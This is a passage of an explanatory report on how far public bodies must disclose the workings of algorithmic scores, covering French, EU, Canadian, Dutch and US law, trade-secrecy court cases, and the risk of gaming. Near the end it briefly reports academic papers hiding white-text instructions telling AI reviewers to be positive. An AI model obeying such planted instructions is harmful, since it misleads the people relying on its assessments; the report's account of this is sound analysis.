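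The Council upheld the law only because of its safeguards. The administration must mention the algorithm in the decision and disclose its main characteristics on request. The Council therefore concluded that the administration may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret. A person who appeals must get an answer that does not rest solely on the algorithm, and a court can require the administration to disclose the algorithm's characteristics. Fully automated decisions may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

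The Council also held that the body in charge must have enough command of the system to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. A system that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision. This does not exclude a neural network that stays fixed after training, because its rules do not change during use and officials can test and approve each new version. The requirement for a detailed explanation is harder to meet, because a neural network's weights do not provide one.

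The Défenseur des droits thinks the difficulty extends to partly automated decisions, because public bodies must disclose the parameters and their weighting for those too. Its report quotes the legal scholar Winston Maxwell, who says that in machine learning the exact weighting "will remain a mystery" and that explanation methods can only approximate it. The report concludes that using such systems for individual decisions is open to question under the current rules, and it recommends that the government determine which ones public services may use.

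The rule requires disclosure of the weighting only "where applicable", so an administration could argue that a neural network has no weighting in the relevant sense and that there is nothing to disclose. The rule would then be strictest for simple points tables and weakest for the systems that people find hardest to understand. The Défenseur's reading avoids this perverse result but casts doubt on much current practice.

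In practice, few administrations seem to follow the publication rule. The Défenseur des droits cites several observers who doubt that it has had much effect, some of whom say it has gone largely unapplied since 2016. An administration that fails to publish faces no penalty. The only sanction is for fully automated decisions, which are void without the required notice. Under the French government's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), a month's silence after a person's request counts as a refusal. The person can then go to the commission on access to documents, but its opinions do not bind the administration, so the next step is a court. Officials also sometimes fail to recognise a request because the writer has not cited the right article of the code.

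The Défenseur receives few complaints about algorithms, and suggests this is because people can't see the process that led to their result, so they dispute the result instead. It recommends a penalty for failing to publish and a national count of who complies. A private group, the Observatoire des algorithmes publics, compiles information on the algorithms that French administrations use. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2026) records that a parliamentary inquiry heard the group's co-founder, Soizic Pénicaud, in March 2026.

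Universities that use local algorithms to rank applicants on Parcoursup, the national admissions platform, are exempt from the general rules on disclosing them, because the legislature wanted to protect the secrecy of selection panels' discussions. The Constitutional Council accepted the exemption in 2020, on condition that each institution publish its criteria after the admissions round and state how far it used an algorithm.

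### European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will produce far more documentation than the French or British rules, but the public will see very little of what regulators receive. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of the scores that public bodies use on people, such as those for benefits, education, employment services, policing and asylum.

The developer of a high-risk system has to prepare a technical file. It covers the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise, the relevance of the different parameters, the training data, and how accurate the system is for the particular groups it will be used on. A regulator can ask for the file and the training data. It can also obtain the source code, but only if it needs the code to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. The Act requires regulators to keep trade secrets confidential, so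 they would hold much of what an outsider would need to judge a score but would not be free to publish it.

Developers must enter each high-risk system in a public database, with its purpose and a "basic and concise" description of the data it uses and its operating logic. A public body that uses the system must register too and add a summary of its assessment of the effects on people's rights, but neither it nor the developer has to list every variable.

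The most useful item in the database may be the instructions for use, which the developer has to upload. These instructions must state the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The instructions for a reoffending score might therefore reveal a gap between men and women like the one in the earlier example. But the figures would come from the developer's own tests rather than from the people a particular public body scores. Police, migration and border systems will be in a closed section of the database, and their developers do not have to upload instructions.

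Under the EU AI Act, the affected person will have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The Défenseur des droits notes that this right applies whether or not a human was involved, but the Act does not define what makes an explanation meaningful. The French right is more exact because the Act does not mention weighting.

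None of these duties applies to high-risk scores yet, so there is no evidence on compliance. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act as adopted also gave public bodies until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. For now, people in EU countries depend on the GDPR's right to meaningful information about automated decisions, which the SCHUFA ruling extended to some scores that a human acts on.

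The Act also excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, because they do not count as AI. A points table that an official drew up by hand will therefore stay out of the database, although it is the easiest kind of score to publish in full.

### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. Before a department starts using a system to make or support decisions about people or businesses, it has to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results.

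The assessment is itself an open scoring system. Officials answer a long list of questions about the decision, the data and the people affected, and each answer carries published points. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system being assessed in level I (up to 25%), II (26–50%), III (51–75%) or IV (above 75%). A department that scores at least 80% on the questions about safeguards gets a 15% deduction, enough to move a system at 55% from level III to level II. Readers can check how the government classified a system, but the published answers describe a department's proposed scoring system only in general terms.

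From level II upwards, the department must have outside experts review the system and must publish the review or a summary of it. If it refuses someone a benefit, it must also explain the system's role, the data, the criteria, the output and the principal factors in the decision. This list resembles the French one but omits the weighting. With some exceptions, departments must release source code that the government owns. For software they buy, they must instead secure the right to inspect and test it, which gives access to auditors and investigators but not to the public.

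The directive appears to have had a modest effect. In April 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden of Western University published a list of 303 automated tools in Canadian government, when the official site held only 18 assessments. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many of the tools are not used in decisions about people and older systems are exempt. Still, the public could not have seen the gap without Redden's list. In November 2025 the government opened its own register, with more than 400 AI systems.

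### The Netherlands

GPAI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) surveys algorithm registers in different countries, some run by national governments, some by cities and others by universities and campaigners. The Dutch government opened its national register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax office, with the help of a risk score, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

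An entry in the Dutch algorithm register can describe an algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data, method, supplier and risks, and the role of officials. A public body could use the method field to publish its weights or its results for each group. No general law requires this, or requires the body to register at all, although the government has pressed ministries to register their more consequential systems.

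In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, of which about 5% were in the register. This is better evidence of how complete the register is than a count of its entries, because the auditors first asked the organisations for all their systems. The result still depends on the organisations knowing which systems they had and reporting them honestly.

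Dutch courts have imposed a stronger duty in one field. In 2017 the country's highest general administrative court considered AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen building and farming projects deposit on protected nature areas. The court held that the responsible ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind partly automated decisions in full, in good time and without being asked. It reasoned that people could not otherwise challenge those decisions on equal terms. That reasoning would apply equally to a benefits score. However, AERIUS was the government's own program, used in decisions about land and permits, so there was no vendor to object and little personal data to protect.

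### Idaho and California

Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk tools is unusually strict. These tools estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime if a judge releases them. The law requires everything the builder used to build or validate a tool, along with the records and written policies on its later use, to be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. Defendants may review all the calculations and data behind their own scores, and no builder or user may claim trade secrecy to withhold the material from a party to a criminal case.

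In principle, this covers all three disclosures, because the weights are among the things a builder uses and the validation data show the outcomes for people in each class. But "open to inspection" is weaker than "published", since a citizen may have to ask for the records. The law does not require anyone to validate a tool, specify which measures a validation must include, or name an agency to enforce these rules. There is little public evidence of how fully courts and counties comply. The bill as first introduced also required proof that a tool was free of bias against protected groups, but legislators dropped that provision and kept the disclosure requirement.

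California's SB 36, passed the same year, is more specific. Each agency that uses a pretrial tool must publish the tool's line items, their scoring and weighting, and details of how staff score each item. The Public Safety Assessment's table of nine factors would satisfy this requirement with little change. The agency must also validate the tool at least every three years and publish its validation studies. The law defines validation as measuring how accurately the tool forecasts missed court dates and new crimes, and whether it has a disparate effect by gender, race or ethnicity.

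California's Judicial Council, which sets policy for the courts, must by law report each year on risk levels, outcomes and accuracy, with breakdowns by group. It began publishing validation reports in 2021. California therefore discloses within-class variation in outcomes, such as how many people at a given risk level missed court. The law doesn't require the council to report how much the characteristics of people at the same risk level vary, or how many people would move to a different level under an equally good model.

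SB 36 is the closest existing model for publishing weights, but the legislature wrote it for points tables. A random forest like HART has no "line items" that each carry a weight, so an agency that bought one would struggle to comply. It would have to either publish something the law does not describe or use a simpler tool. For bail decisions, a simpler tool may lose little accuracy, given how well short lists of factors predict reoffending. SB 36's wording would work badly for a system that reads medical letters.

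Both state laws cover a single kind of decision, and a wider California law has had discouraging results. The 2023 law required the state's technology department to inventory "high-risk" automated decision systems across the state government. In May 2025 Khari Johnson reported in CalMatters that the department had asked nearly 200 state bodies and that none had declared any. California's prisons were using COMPAS at the time, and its unemployment office had used software that scored claims for fraud.

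## What can trade secrecy block, and when have courts overridden it?

Idaho bars trade secrecy claims against defendants who want to see how a pretrial tool scored them. In most other places, a vendor can object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and the objection is much stronger for some parts of a scoring system than for others. Several courts have overridden it, but they have usually given the information to the people in the case rather than to the public.

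### The legal test

EU countries share a definition of a trade secret from a directive of 2016. It has three conditions, which appear in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about a secret credit score:

- The information is secret, in that people who normally deal with such information don't generally know it and cannot easily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
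- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The first condition can apply to a combination as well as to its parts, so a list of variables may be secret even if every variable on it is familiar. Stamping "confidential" on a document helps a vendor meet the third condition, but not the other two.

The UK copied the definition into regulations in 2018 and kept it after leaving the EU. British judges also apply the older law of confidence, which forbids people to misuse information they received under a duty to keep it private. American federal law and nearly all states use a similar test. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily work it out.

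The owner of a trade secret doesn't have to publish it, but can take legal action only against people who obtained, used or revealed it improperly. A rival is free to discover the same thing independently, and generally to work it out by testing a product it bought, unless it agreed not to. A patent, by contrast, lets an inventor stop everyone else from using an invention for up to 20 years in return for publishing it.

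### Freedom of information

In the UK, anyone can ask a public body for information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Two of its exemptions matter most for scores the body has bought.

Section 41 covers information the body obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue. Section 43 covers trade secrets and any other information whose release would harm, or would be likely to harm, somebody's commercial interests.

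Under section 43, the body may withhold information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release. Section 41 has no separate public interest test, but anyone sued for breach of confidence can argue that the public interest justified the disclosure, so officials have to consider much the same question. When the arguments are evenly matched, a council that holds a vendor's table of weights would have to release it if only section 43 applied, but could refuse under section 41.

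A public body also needs evidence of commercial harm to withhold information on that ground. In 2006 the Information Tribunal considered a deal between Ryanair and the council that owned Derry's airport. The council said publication would hurt Ryanair, but the tribunal would not accept the council's guesses about another organisation's interests.

American federal law is more favourable to vendors. Its exemption for commercial information has no public interest test, and in 2019 the Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use. A firm no longer has to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Information now qualifies if the firm normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, although the agency must still foresee some harm from releasing it. State laws, which vary, apply to most police forces, courts and schools.

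The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises Britain's health service on whether treatments are worth their cost, refused a request for a working copy of its economic model for Alzheimer's drugs. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the Freedom of Information Act, found that NICE had correctly relied on section 41, which exempts information given in confidence (ICO, *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence*, 2007). Seven months later, in a separate case about drugs in the same appraisal, the Court of Appeal found that no duty of confidence prevented NICE from releasing its model to a drug company.

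### The test applied to each part of a score

| Part of the system | Who usually controls it | Strength of the vendor's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Variable list | Vendor or public body | Weak for questions that people answer about themselves; stronger for variables the vendor invented |
| Bought data | Vendor or its suppliers | Strong for the data; weaker for the name of each source |
| Weights | Vendor, unless the public body commissioned or trained the model | Strong for complex models; weaker for simple scores that outsiders can test |
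| Training data | Vendor, or the public body if it supplied its own records | Strong for the vendor's own collection; weaker for a summary |
| Thresholds | Usually the public body | Weak |
| Error rates | Public body, if it records outcomes | Weak for the public body's own figures; arguable for the vendor's tests |

**Variables.** A company cannot keep a question secret from the people who have to answer it, and defendants answer much of the COMPAS questionnaire themselves. The company has a stronger case for secrecy when it constructed a variable through long trial and error, such as the number of times a claimant changed address in the months before filing. A rival that learned this variable predicts fraud could save months of work.

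When a public body buys data for a score, the data itself is the seller's product. CACI would struggle to charge police commissioners for Acorn licences if the Home Office published the Acorn data. Naming a data source reveals much less than publishing its contents. However, the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet treated both its exact data sources and its calculation logic as secret, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

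**Weights.** These can be valuable, but those of a simple score are hard to keep secret if people can try it out. Suppose the Austrian employment service had put its short-term model online as a calculator without publishing the equation. A user could enter a man and a woman who were otherwise identical and get chances of 52.5% and 49.0%. Turning the logistic formula round gives each person's total:

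z = ln( chance / (1 − chance) )

The man's total is 0.10 and the woman's is −0.04, so the coefficient for being a woman is −0.14. The equation has a starting number and 22 coefficients, so someone could recover all of it by entering 23 well-chosen imaginary people, as long as the calculator did not round its answers too much. Nobody could recover a large neural network's billions of weights this way, although a rival could train an imitation on its answers.

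A public body that rents a language model can still publish a prompt its own staff wrote, because the vendor can't claim trade secrecy over an official's document.

A vendor that has spent years collecting photographs or credit histories to train a model has a strong trade secrecy claim to them. When a model is trained on a public body's own records, the usual objection to publishing them is privacy. Even a vendor with a strong claim could disclose how many women its data covers, or which years the data comes from, with little harm to its business.

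A **threshold**, such as a score of 70 above which everyone is investigated, is a policy and staffing choice that officials usually make. A competing vendor could gain little from knowing it.

**Error rates** are the oddest case. Keeping a poor error rate secret is worth money to the vendor, because customers might leave if they found out. The vendor could therefore argue that the error rate has "commercial value" as a secret. This seems a strange use of a law meant to stop rivals from taking one another's work, but the wording does not clearly rule it out for tests that the vendor ran itself.

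### Figures that the public body can calculate itself

Trade secrecy should be less of a barrier to publishing within-class variation than to publishing variables or weights. The police force in the earlier example could calculate, without knowing any of the weights, that 30% of the people in its high band reoffended.

A rival would also learn very little from a table of such rates. It could not rebuild the model just from knowing that the three bands reoffended at 5%, 15% and 30%. But publishing all 10,000 case records with their scores would let a rival train its own model to reproduce the scores.

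Section 41 would be difficult to use in the UK, because the force did not obtain the 30% figure from the vendor. The vendor could still argue under section 43 that releasing the figure would reduce its sales. But if the figure would put off other buyers, it probably also matters to the people the police score, so the public interest in releasing it is strong.

The contract may be a bigger obstacle. Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests without the supplier's consent. Programmers call these "DeWitt clauses", after the computer scientist David DeWitt, whose tests in the 1980s showed an Oracle database performing poorly. A British public body can't contract out of the Freedom of Information Act, so such a clause would not by itself defeat a request. But it could deter the body from publishing the figures unless somebody requests them.

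A public body can't always produce the figures alone. The vendor may run the whole service and keep the records, or it may add purchased data that the public body never sees, in which case the body couldn't measure how much people in the same band differ on those variables. The body also needs an outcome to check the score against. A police force can see whether someone was arrested again, but nobody can later look up how good a teacher was. This became a serious problem in a Houston case.

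### Three British cases

The first dispute was over the model for Alzheimer's drugs. NICE compares treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a unit that combines how long people live with how well they live. It normally recommends treatments that cost less than about £20,000 per QALY and rarely accepts more than £30,000. The model calculates this cost, so a small change in an assumption can change whether patients get a drug.

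NICE gave the drug company Eisai a read-only copy of its spreadsheet model, so Eisai could see the numbers but could not test how changing an assumption affected the result. NICE argued that it had disclosed enough, that the working version was confidential and that releasing it would cause delay. In May 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required NICE to let consultees test the model with a working version, because NICE used one to check the model and required companies to provide working versions of the models they submitted (Law Gazette, *Caroline Elizabeth Bone v Newham London Borough Council*, a collection of case reports named after an unrelated dispute).

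The confidentiality argument failed because the health secretary had commissioned the model from academics under a contract that did not stop NICE from sharing it. PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* reports that the company and the other consultees got 42 days to study the working version and comment. NICE then accepted that it had to release working models to consultees on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*.

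A public body that pays for a model can therefore avoid much of the problem by checking the contract before signing. The judges did not have to decide what would happen if a third party that owned part of the model had insisted on secrecy.

That question arose a year later in the High Court in *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009), the closest British case to a dispute about weights. NICE had assessed osteoporosis treatments using a model that relied on equations to estimate a woman's risk of a fracture from variables such as age, bone density, smoking and earlier fractures. The modeller told the court that nobody could properly understand the variables' influence without their coefficients.

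John Kanis, a professor at Sheffield, owned the equations and coefficients and had supplied them only on a promise of confidentiality. NICE could not even release a read-only spreadsheet, because readers could have worked out the equations from the results in its cells. NICE's own appraisal committee, whose recommendations affected a very large number of patients, had not seen the model.

NICE's chairman, Sir Michael Rawlins, said that if NICE refused all confidential evidence, it would have to judge new drugs without some of the most important data, but that if it broke its promises of confidentiality, nobody would trust it with data again. The judge, Mr Justice Holman, accepted that NICE could not break its promise. He held that it should not normally agree to secrecy, but could do so exceptionally for important material if it had tried hard enough to get permission to disclose it. Even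 after promising secrecy, it had to keep taking all reasonable steps to get that permission.

NICE lost because it had not done so. In February 2008 Kanis offered in principle to make his algorithms available and asked to meet the chief executive, Andrew Dillon. Another director telephoned instead, and Kanis repeated that he would rather speak to Dillon. Dillon wrote him a letter that never arrived, and a few more emails followed. The correspondence ended after Dillon replied that Kanis's position was "finally, made clear". The judge thought a meeting was the obvious next step. Kanis told the court that he would let named people see the coefficients in confidence.

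PharmaTimes' *NICE must reveal economic model for osteoporosis drugs* reports that, after the ruling, NICE promised to make "every endeavour" to persuade the owner to agree to disclosure. Servier was a modest victory for disclosure, because the judge did not hold that the public, or even the consultees, had a right to the coefficients regardless of the owner's wishes. But the case shows that officials may say a secret cannot be disclosed when they have hardly discussed it with its owner.

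NICE's *Guidelines for the release of company data into the public domain* require the owner of information that cannot be released to be ready to say publicly that it is confidential and to provide evidence that justifies this. Otherwise, NICE may conclude that the information is no longer confidential.

The third case concerned NeoFace, a facial recognition program that South Wales Police bought from the Japanese company NEC. It compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist, gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts officers to scores above a threshold. Ed Bridges challenged its use after the police scanned him twice, once at a protest. One of his arguments relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes. Goudie (2020) explains in *PSED* that the duty concerns how a body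 makes decisions, not their outcome, but that it applies to policies that look neutral and may turn out not to be.

NEC withheld the details of its training data for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020) records the company's statement that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnic groups. The police could not tell whether the program discriminated, and Bridges's expert, Anil Jain, said that he could not tell either without seeing the data.

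The judges found that the force had broken the equality duty. They thought NEC's reluctance might be understandable but did not excuse the police, who could not pass their legal duty on to a supplier. Goulding (2021), a lawyer at the campaign group Liberty, concludes in the presentation *Bridges v South Wales Police PSED reflections* that a public body can't use a lack of evidence as a defence. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see the case as a choice about whether the government or the person affected has to test an algorithm, and welcome the guidance it gave public bodies.

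The court did not order NEC to disclose anything, and the police did not need the training data to meet the duty. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory published the results of testing NEC's software on volunteers. At the threshold the laboratory recommended, it found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups, but at lower thresholds Black people had more false matches. Because the laboratory measured the errors directly, the public got the most important figures without NEC disclosing its data.

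### What the EU's Court of Justice decided

A phone company refused an Austrian woman a mobile contract worth €10 a month because a secret automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she could not afford it. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that implied very good credit and told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but neither explained the refusal.

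An Austrian court had already decided that she should get more information. To enforce that decision, a second court, in Vienna, asked an expert what the company would have to hand over. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value each factor contributed and the ranges within which a factor earned the same value. It also included scores from the surrounding year, so that she could check whether the company's account was true. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this, and whether trade secrecy could limit what she received.

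The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company had to give one even though the calculation was complex. But a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, since most people would not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far a change in the person's data would have altered the result.

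This reasoning does not favour publishing weights, although following its suggestion could reveal some of them. In the Austrian employment model, telling a woman what her chance would have been without her care duties would reveal the coefficient for care duties. A vendor with a simple score would struggle to give many accurate explanations while keeping the formula secret.

Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to tell that person. Austrian law had generally denied people access where it would endanger a business secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country may not decide the outcome in advance.

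The judgment matters to public bodies because the same right covers their fully automated decisions, as well as bought scores that play a decisive role in the buyer's decision. But it does not entitle the public to any information. An authority that hears 50 complaints about the same vendor may examine the same trade secret 50 times and still be unable to publish it.

### Italy and Spain

Italian judges have gone further, in disputes over how the education ministry assigned teachers to schools. Teachers had listed where they wanted to work, and the law gave higher-ranked teachers first choice. *Algorithmic Decisions and Transparency* (Monterossi, 2019) describes how the algorithm did not follow the ranking. It sent some highly ranked teachers far from home and gave places they had wanted to lower-ranked teachers.

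The regional court in Lazio had objected to any use of computers in such procedures. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, corrected this approach, according to *Italy* (Galetta and D'Ancona, 2026). It held that the ministry could use an algorithm but had to make it fully knowable, including who had built it, how it reached decisions, what priorities it applied and which data it treated as relevant. The last two items come close to a requirement to disclose weights and variables. The court found the procedure defective because nobody could understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts.

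In December 2019 the Council of State said that a company supplying software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it, and so could not rely on confidentiality. This is the broadest rejection of vendors' secrecy in any of these rulings. But the software in dispute followed rules that people had written, so the judges did not have to decide what a vendor of neural networks must hand over.

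The Lazio court applied similar reasoning in 2020, when candidates in a public competition requested the source code of software made by CINECA, a consortium of Italian universities. The software showed the questions, saved the answers and encrypted them for the examiners. The ministry argued that the code was not an administrative document and that releasing it would harm CINECA's commercial interests. The court rejected both arguments, reasoning that if the code were exempt, people would have fewer rights whenever an authority used a computer instead of paper (Ramotti 2025, *A Transparent Decision-Making in the Digital Age*). Ramotti doubts that source code alone lets people understand why they got a particular decision. This is especially true of machine learning, where much of what determines a decision is in the trained model.

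Italian courts also expect companies to prove that a secret exists. AIPPI's *Trade Secrets and access to documents in public tenders* describes rulings under which bidders who object to disclosure must provide technical documents, studies and precise descriptions, not just a general statement that the bid contains know-how. The same standard would be useful for scoring systems because vendors would have to identify the secret part instead of withholding the whole file.

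In Spain, a program called BOSCO decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The Civio Foundation, which campaigns for open government, asked for the program's source code after finding that it wrongly rejected some people. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned their decisions and ordered the government to give Civio the code.

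The judges connected access to public information with democratic control of decisions that officials have delegated to computers. They held that intellectual property does not automatically defeat the right of access, and that general security fears did not outweigh it. BOSCO is a strong precedent for opening software that applies legal rules, but a weaker one for overriding a vendor's secrets, because the government owned the program.

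### The United States: keeping the secret but limiting its use

American courts have been more willing to protect trade secrets. In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy without knowing how the vendor weighted the inputs.

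The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016. It pointed out that he could check his answers to the questionnaire and the public records behind the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it told judges not to use a COMPAS score to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing the scores to carry written warnings, including that the vendor's secrecy prevents disclosure of how the score weighs the factors.

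By checking the inputs, Loomis could have found any arrest in his record that never happened, but he could not have found out how much his age contributed to his score, or argued that it counted for too much. The judge learns from the warning that this information is missing, but the warning gives no one a way to obtain it.

Teachers in Houston had more success in 2017. Their school district used scores from the software company SAS, which compared pupils' progress in tests with the progress predicted by its model. The district could dismiss teachers with low scores, but it did not have the formula and could not check the results. If a teacher found a mistake, the district would not simply correct it, because changing one teacher's score could change everyone else's. The teachers' expert inspected some of the material in confidence but could not reproduce the scores.

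A federal judge allowed the teachers' constitutional due process claim to go to trial. A public employer that can dismiss an employee only for good cause must give the employee enough information to show that the employer has made a mistake. The judge thought the proper remedy for an unfair policy based on a secret score was to end the policy, without making SAS publish its formula. The district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

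Perhaps the simplest answer to vendors who say their secrets are their property is that a company may keep its formula secret but has no right to have a public body base decisions on it.

A law that forces vendors to disclose may conflict with another part of the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take property without paying for it. In 1984 the Supreme Court decided that this rule can protect trade secrets in the test data that Monsanto had submitted to get its pesticides approved. The government might owe compensation for revealing data that it had promised to keep secret when Monsanto submitted it. But it owed nothing for data submitted when the law already allowed disclosure, because Monsanto had accepted that condition in return for permission to sell.

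In 2002 a federal appeals court used the same part of the constitution to strike down a Massachusetts law that could have led to the publication of each cigarette brand's ingredients. Vendors would probably cite the case, because an ingredient list is similar to a list of variables. An American state would be safest announcing its disclosure rules before it signs new contracts. Vendors that dislike the rules could then choose not to bid, and the state would avoid most arguments about broken promises.

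### Would vendors stop investing or leave?

Vendors say secrecy lets them recover the cost of developing better products. Suppose a company spends £2 million collecting data and building a fraud score, and needs to charge each public body £100,000 a year to recover its costs. If the first customer publishes everything, a rival could copy the score and charge £30,000. Investors who expect this might not fund the next product. Companies with plenty of private customers might also stop selling to public bodies, which would have fewer products to choose from.

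The argument for trade secrecy is strongest for products that are expensive to build and cheap to copy. It does not fit a points table that anyone could derive from a court's records in a few weeks. It also depends on a copied score working equally well elsewhere. A model fitted to one city's benefit claims may need new data and testing before another city can use it. Customers also often pay for installation, training and support as well as for the formula.

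Vendors have protections other than secrecy. Copyright prevents rivals from copying published code without permission, and a contract can reserve commercial use to the vendor. Neither fully replaces secrecy, since copyright does not protect the idea behind a formula. A 2014 US Supreme Court ruling also made software harder to patent, which gave companies another reason to rely on secrecy.

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler answered part of the vendors' case in a 2018 article about criminal trials. She argued that trade secret law exists to stop business rivals from taking unfair advantage, and that a defendant checking the evidence is not usually a rival. A judge can also forbid the defence from sharing the information, as American judges do when companies sue each other. Wexler thought it wrong to give a company's competitors better access to its secrets than to a defendant facing prison.

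One of Wexler's examples was Martell Chubbs. A DNA program called TrueAllele had helped link him to a 1977 murder, and in 2015 a California appeals court decided that the program's maker did not have to show his lawyers the source code. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court took a view closer to Wexler's and ordered that the defence in another case get access to TrueAllele's code, subject to confidentiality.

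Wexler's argument for giving defendants access is convincing, but it does not show that publication is harmless, because competitors can read published weights too. A 2007 article by David Levine is more useful on that question. It argued that companies which take over public functions, such as running voting machines, should not keep the secrecy they have in ordinary commerce. Citizens can't easily choose another provider of elections, and the government would have been accountable for the work if it had done it itself. The Council of State later reasoned similarly about Italian vendors.

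There is little evidence on how vendors respond when public bodies ask them to disclose how their programs work. For a study published in 2018, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 records requests to public bodies in 23 American states, asking about six kinds of prediction program. Most of the bodies supplied little about how the programs worked. Trade secrecy was one reason, but often the body had no useful documents because it had never required the vendor to provide them. Many public bodies seem not to have asked vendors for much, so we can't tell from the study how many vendors would have refused.

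When people pressed for disclosure, the results were mixed. SAS kept its formula secret but lost one use of its scores in Houston. Kanis first refused to supply his coefficients without a promise of secrecy, but later offered to show them to named people. The makers of STRmix, which competes with TrueAllele, let defence experts inspect its code under a confidentiality agreement, and American laboratories still buy it.

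Drug companies have also kept submitting products to NICE since it had to share its working models. But English health authorities must normally fund what NICE recommends, so a company that stays away gives up a large market. A vendor that earns most of its money from banks and sells a few scores to councils could leave much more easily, so its threat to withdraw is more credible. The council may, however, be able to replace its product with an open score that works about as well.

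## Would publication let people cheat or expose personal data?

Even if every vendor agreed to publish, public bodies would still have two reasons to refuse. People who know how a score works might cheat, and a published model might reveal information about the people whose records were used to train it.

### The gaming argument

Gaming means changing one's answers or behaviour to get a better score. The argument that publication would encourage it has four steps:

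1. People learn the rule from what the public body publishes.
2. They can change the variables cheaply.
3. The change does not alter what the score is meant to measure.
4. The score therefore gets worse.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game a score in only a narrow range of situations, even when a public body discloses a lot. They would ask how closely the variables match what ought to decide the outcome, how easily people can alter them, and whether doing so leads to wrong decisions.

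A list of variables is usually not enough to reveal the rule. Someone who knows the 30 variables in a fraud score, but not the weights or the threshold, can't tell which answers to change or by how much. But even when the rule is secret, a gang can learn a good deal about it by making repeated claims, which an honest claimant who applies once cannot do. The First-tier Tribunal's *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), a ruling on benefit fraud systems, describes five criminals who made false claims totalling £53.9 million. They used fake documents, and when a claim failed they tried again until one succeeded.

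Cheating pays, on average, only if:

gain × rise in the chance of success > cost of the change + penalty × chance of getting caught

Suppose a false answer raises the chance of getting a £1,000 payment by 20 percentage points, which makes it worth £200. With a £2,000 penalty and a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is £100, so lying pays. If officials compare answers with tax records and catch half the liars, the expected penalty is £1,000 and lying no longer pays. The cost and the chance of getting caught vary a lot between variables:

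| Variable | How a person could change it | How officials could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Age, past convictions | Only by corrupting an official record | Registers and court files |
| Declared income | By writing a different number | Tax data, which miss cash earnings |
| People in the household | By leaving someone off the form | Home visits, which are slow and intrusive |
| Flights a couple took together | By paying for the flights | Travel records |
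| Missed appointments | By turning up | The body's own records |
| Wording of a letter | By rewriting it | Hardly at all |

The Public Safety Assessment, the American bail score with nine published factors, is hard to game. Defendants can't change their age or past convictions, and they can avoid adding points for missed court dates only by attending, which is what the court wants.

Language models that read free text are much easier to game. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 academic papers with hidden instructions, some in white text, for AI reviewers to be positive. The writers didn't need to see a reviewer's prompt to do this. But if a public body published its exact prompt and model version, applicants could also test drafts privately until one scored well. The gaming objection is therefore strongest for language models, which is another reason to use them only to extract facts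 that staff can check.

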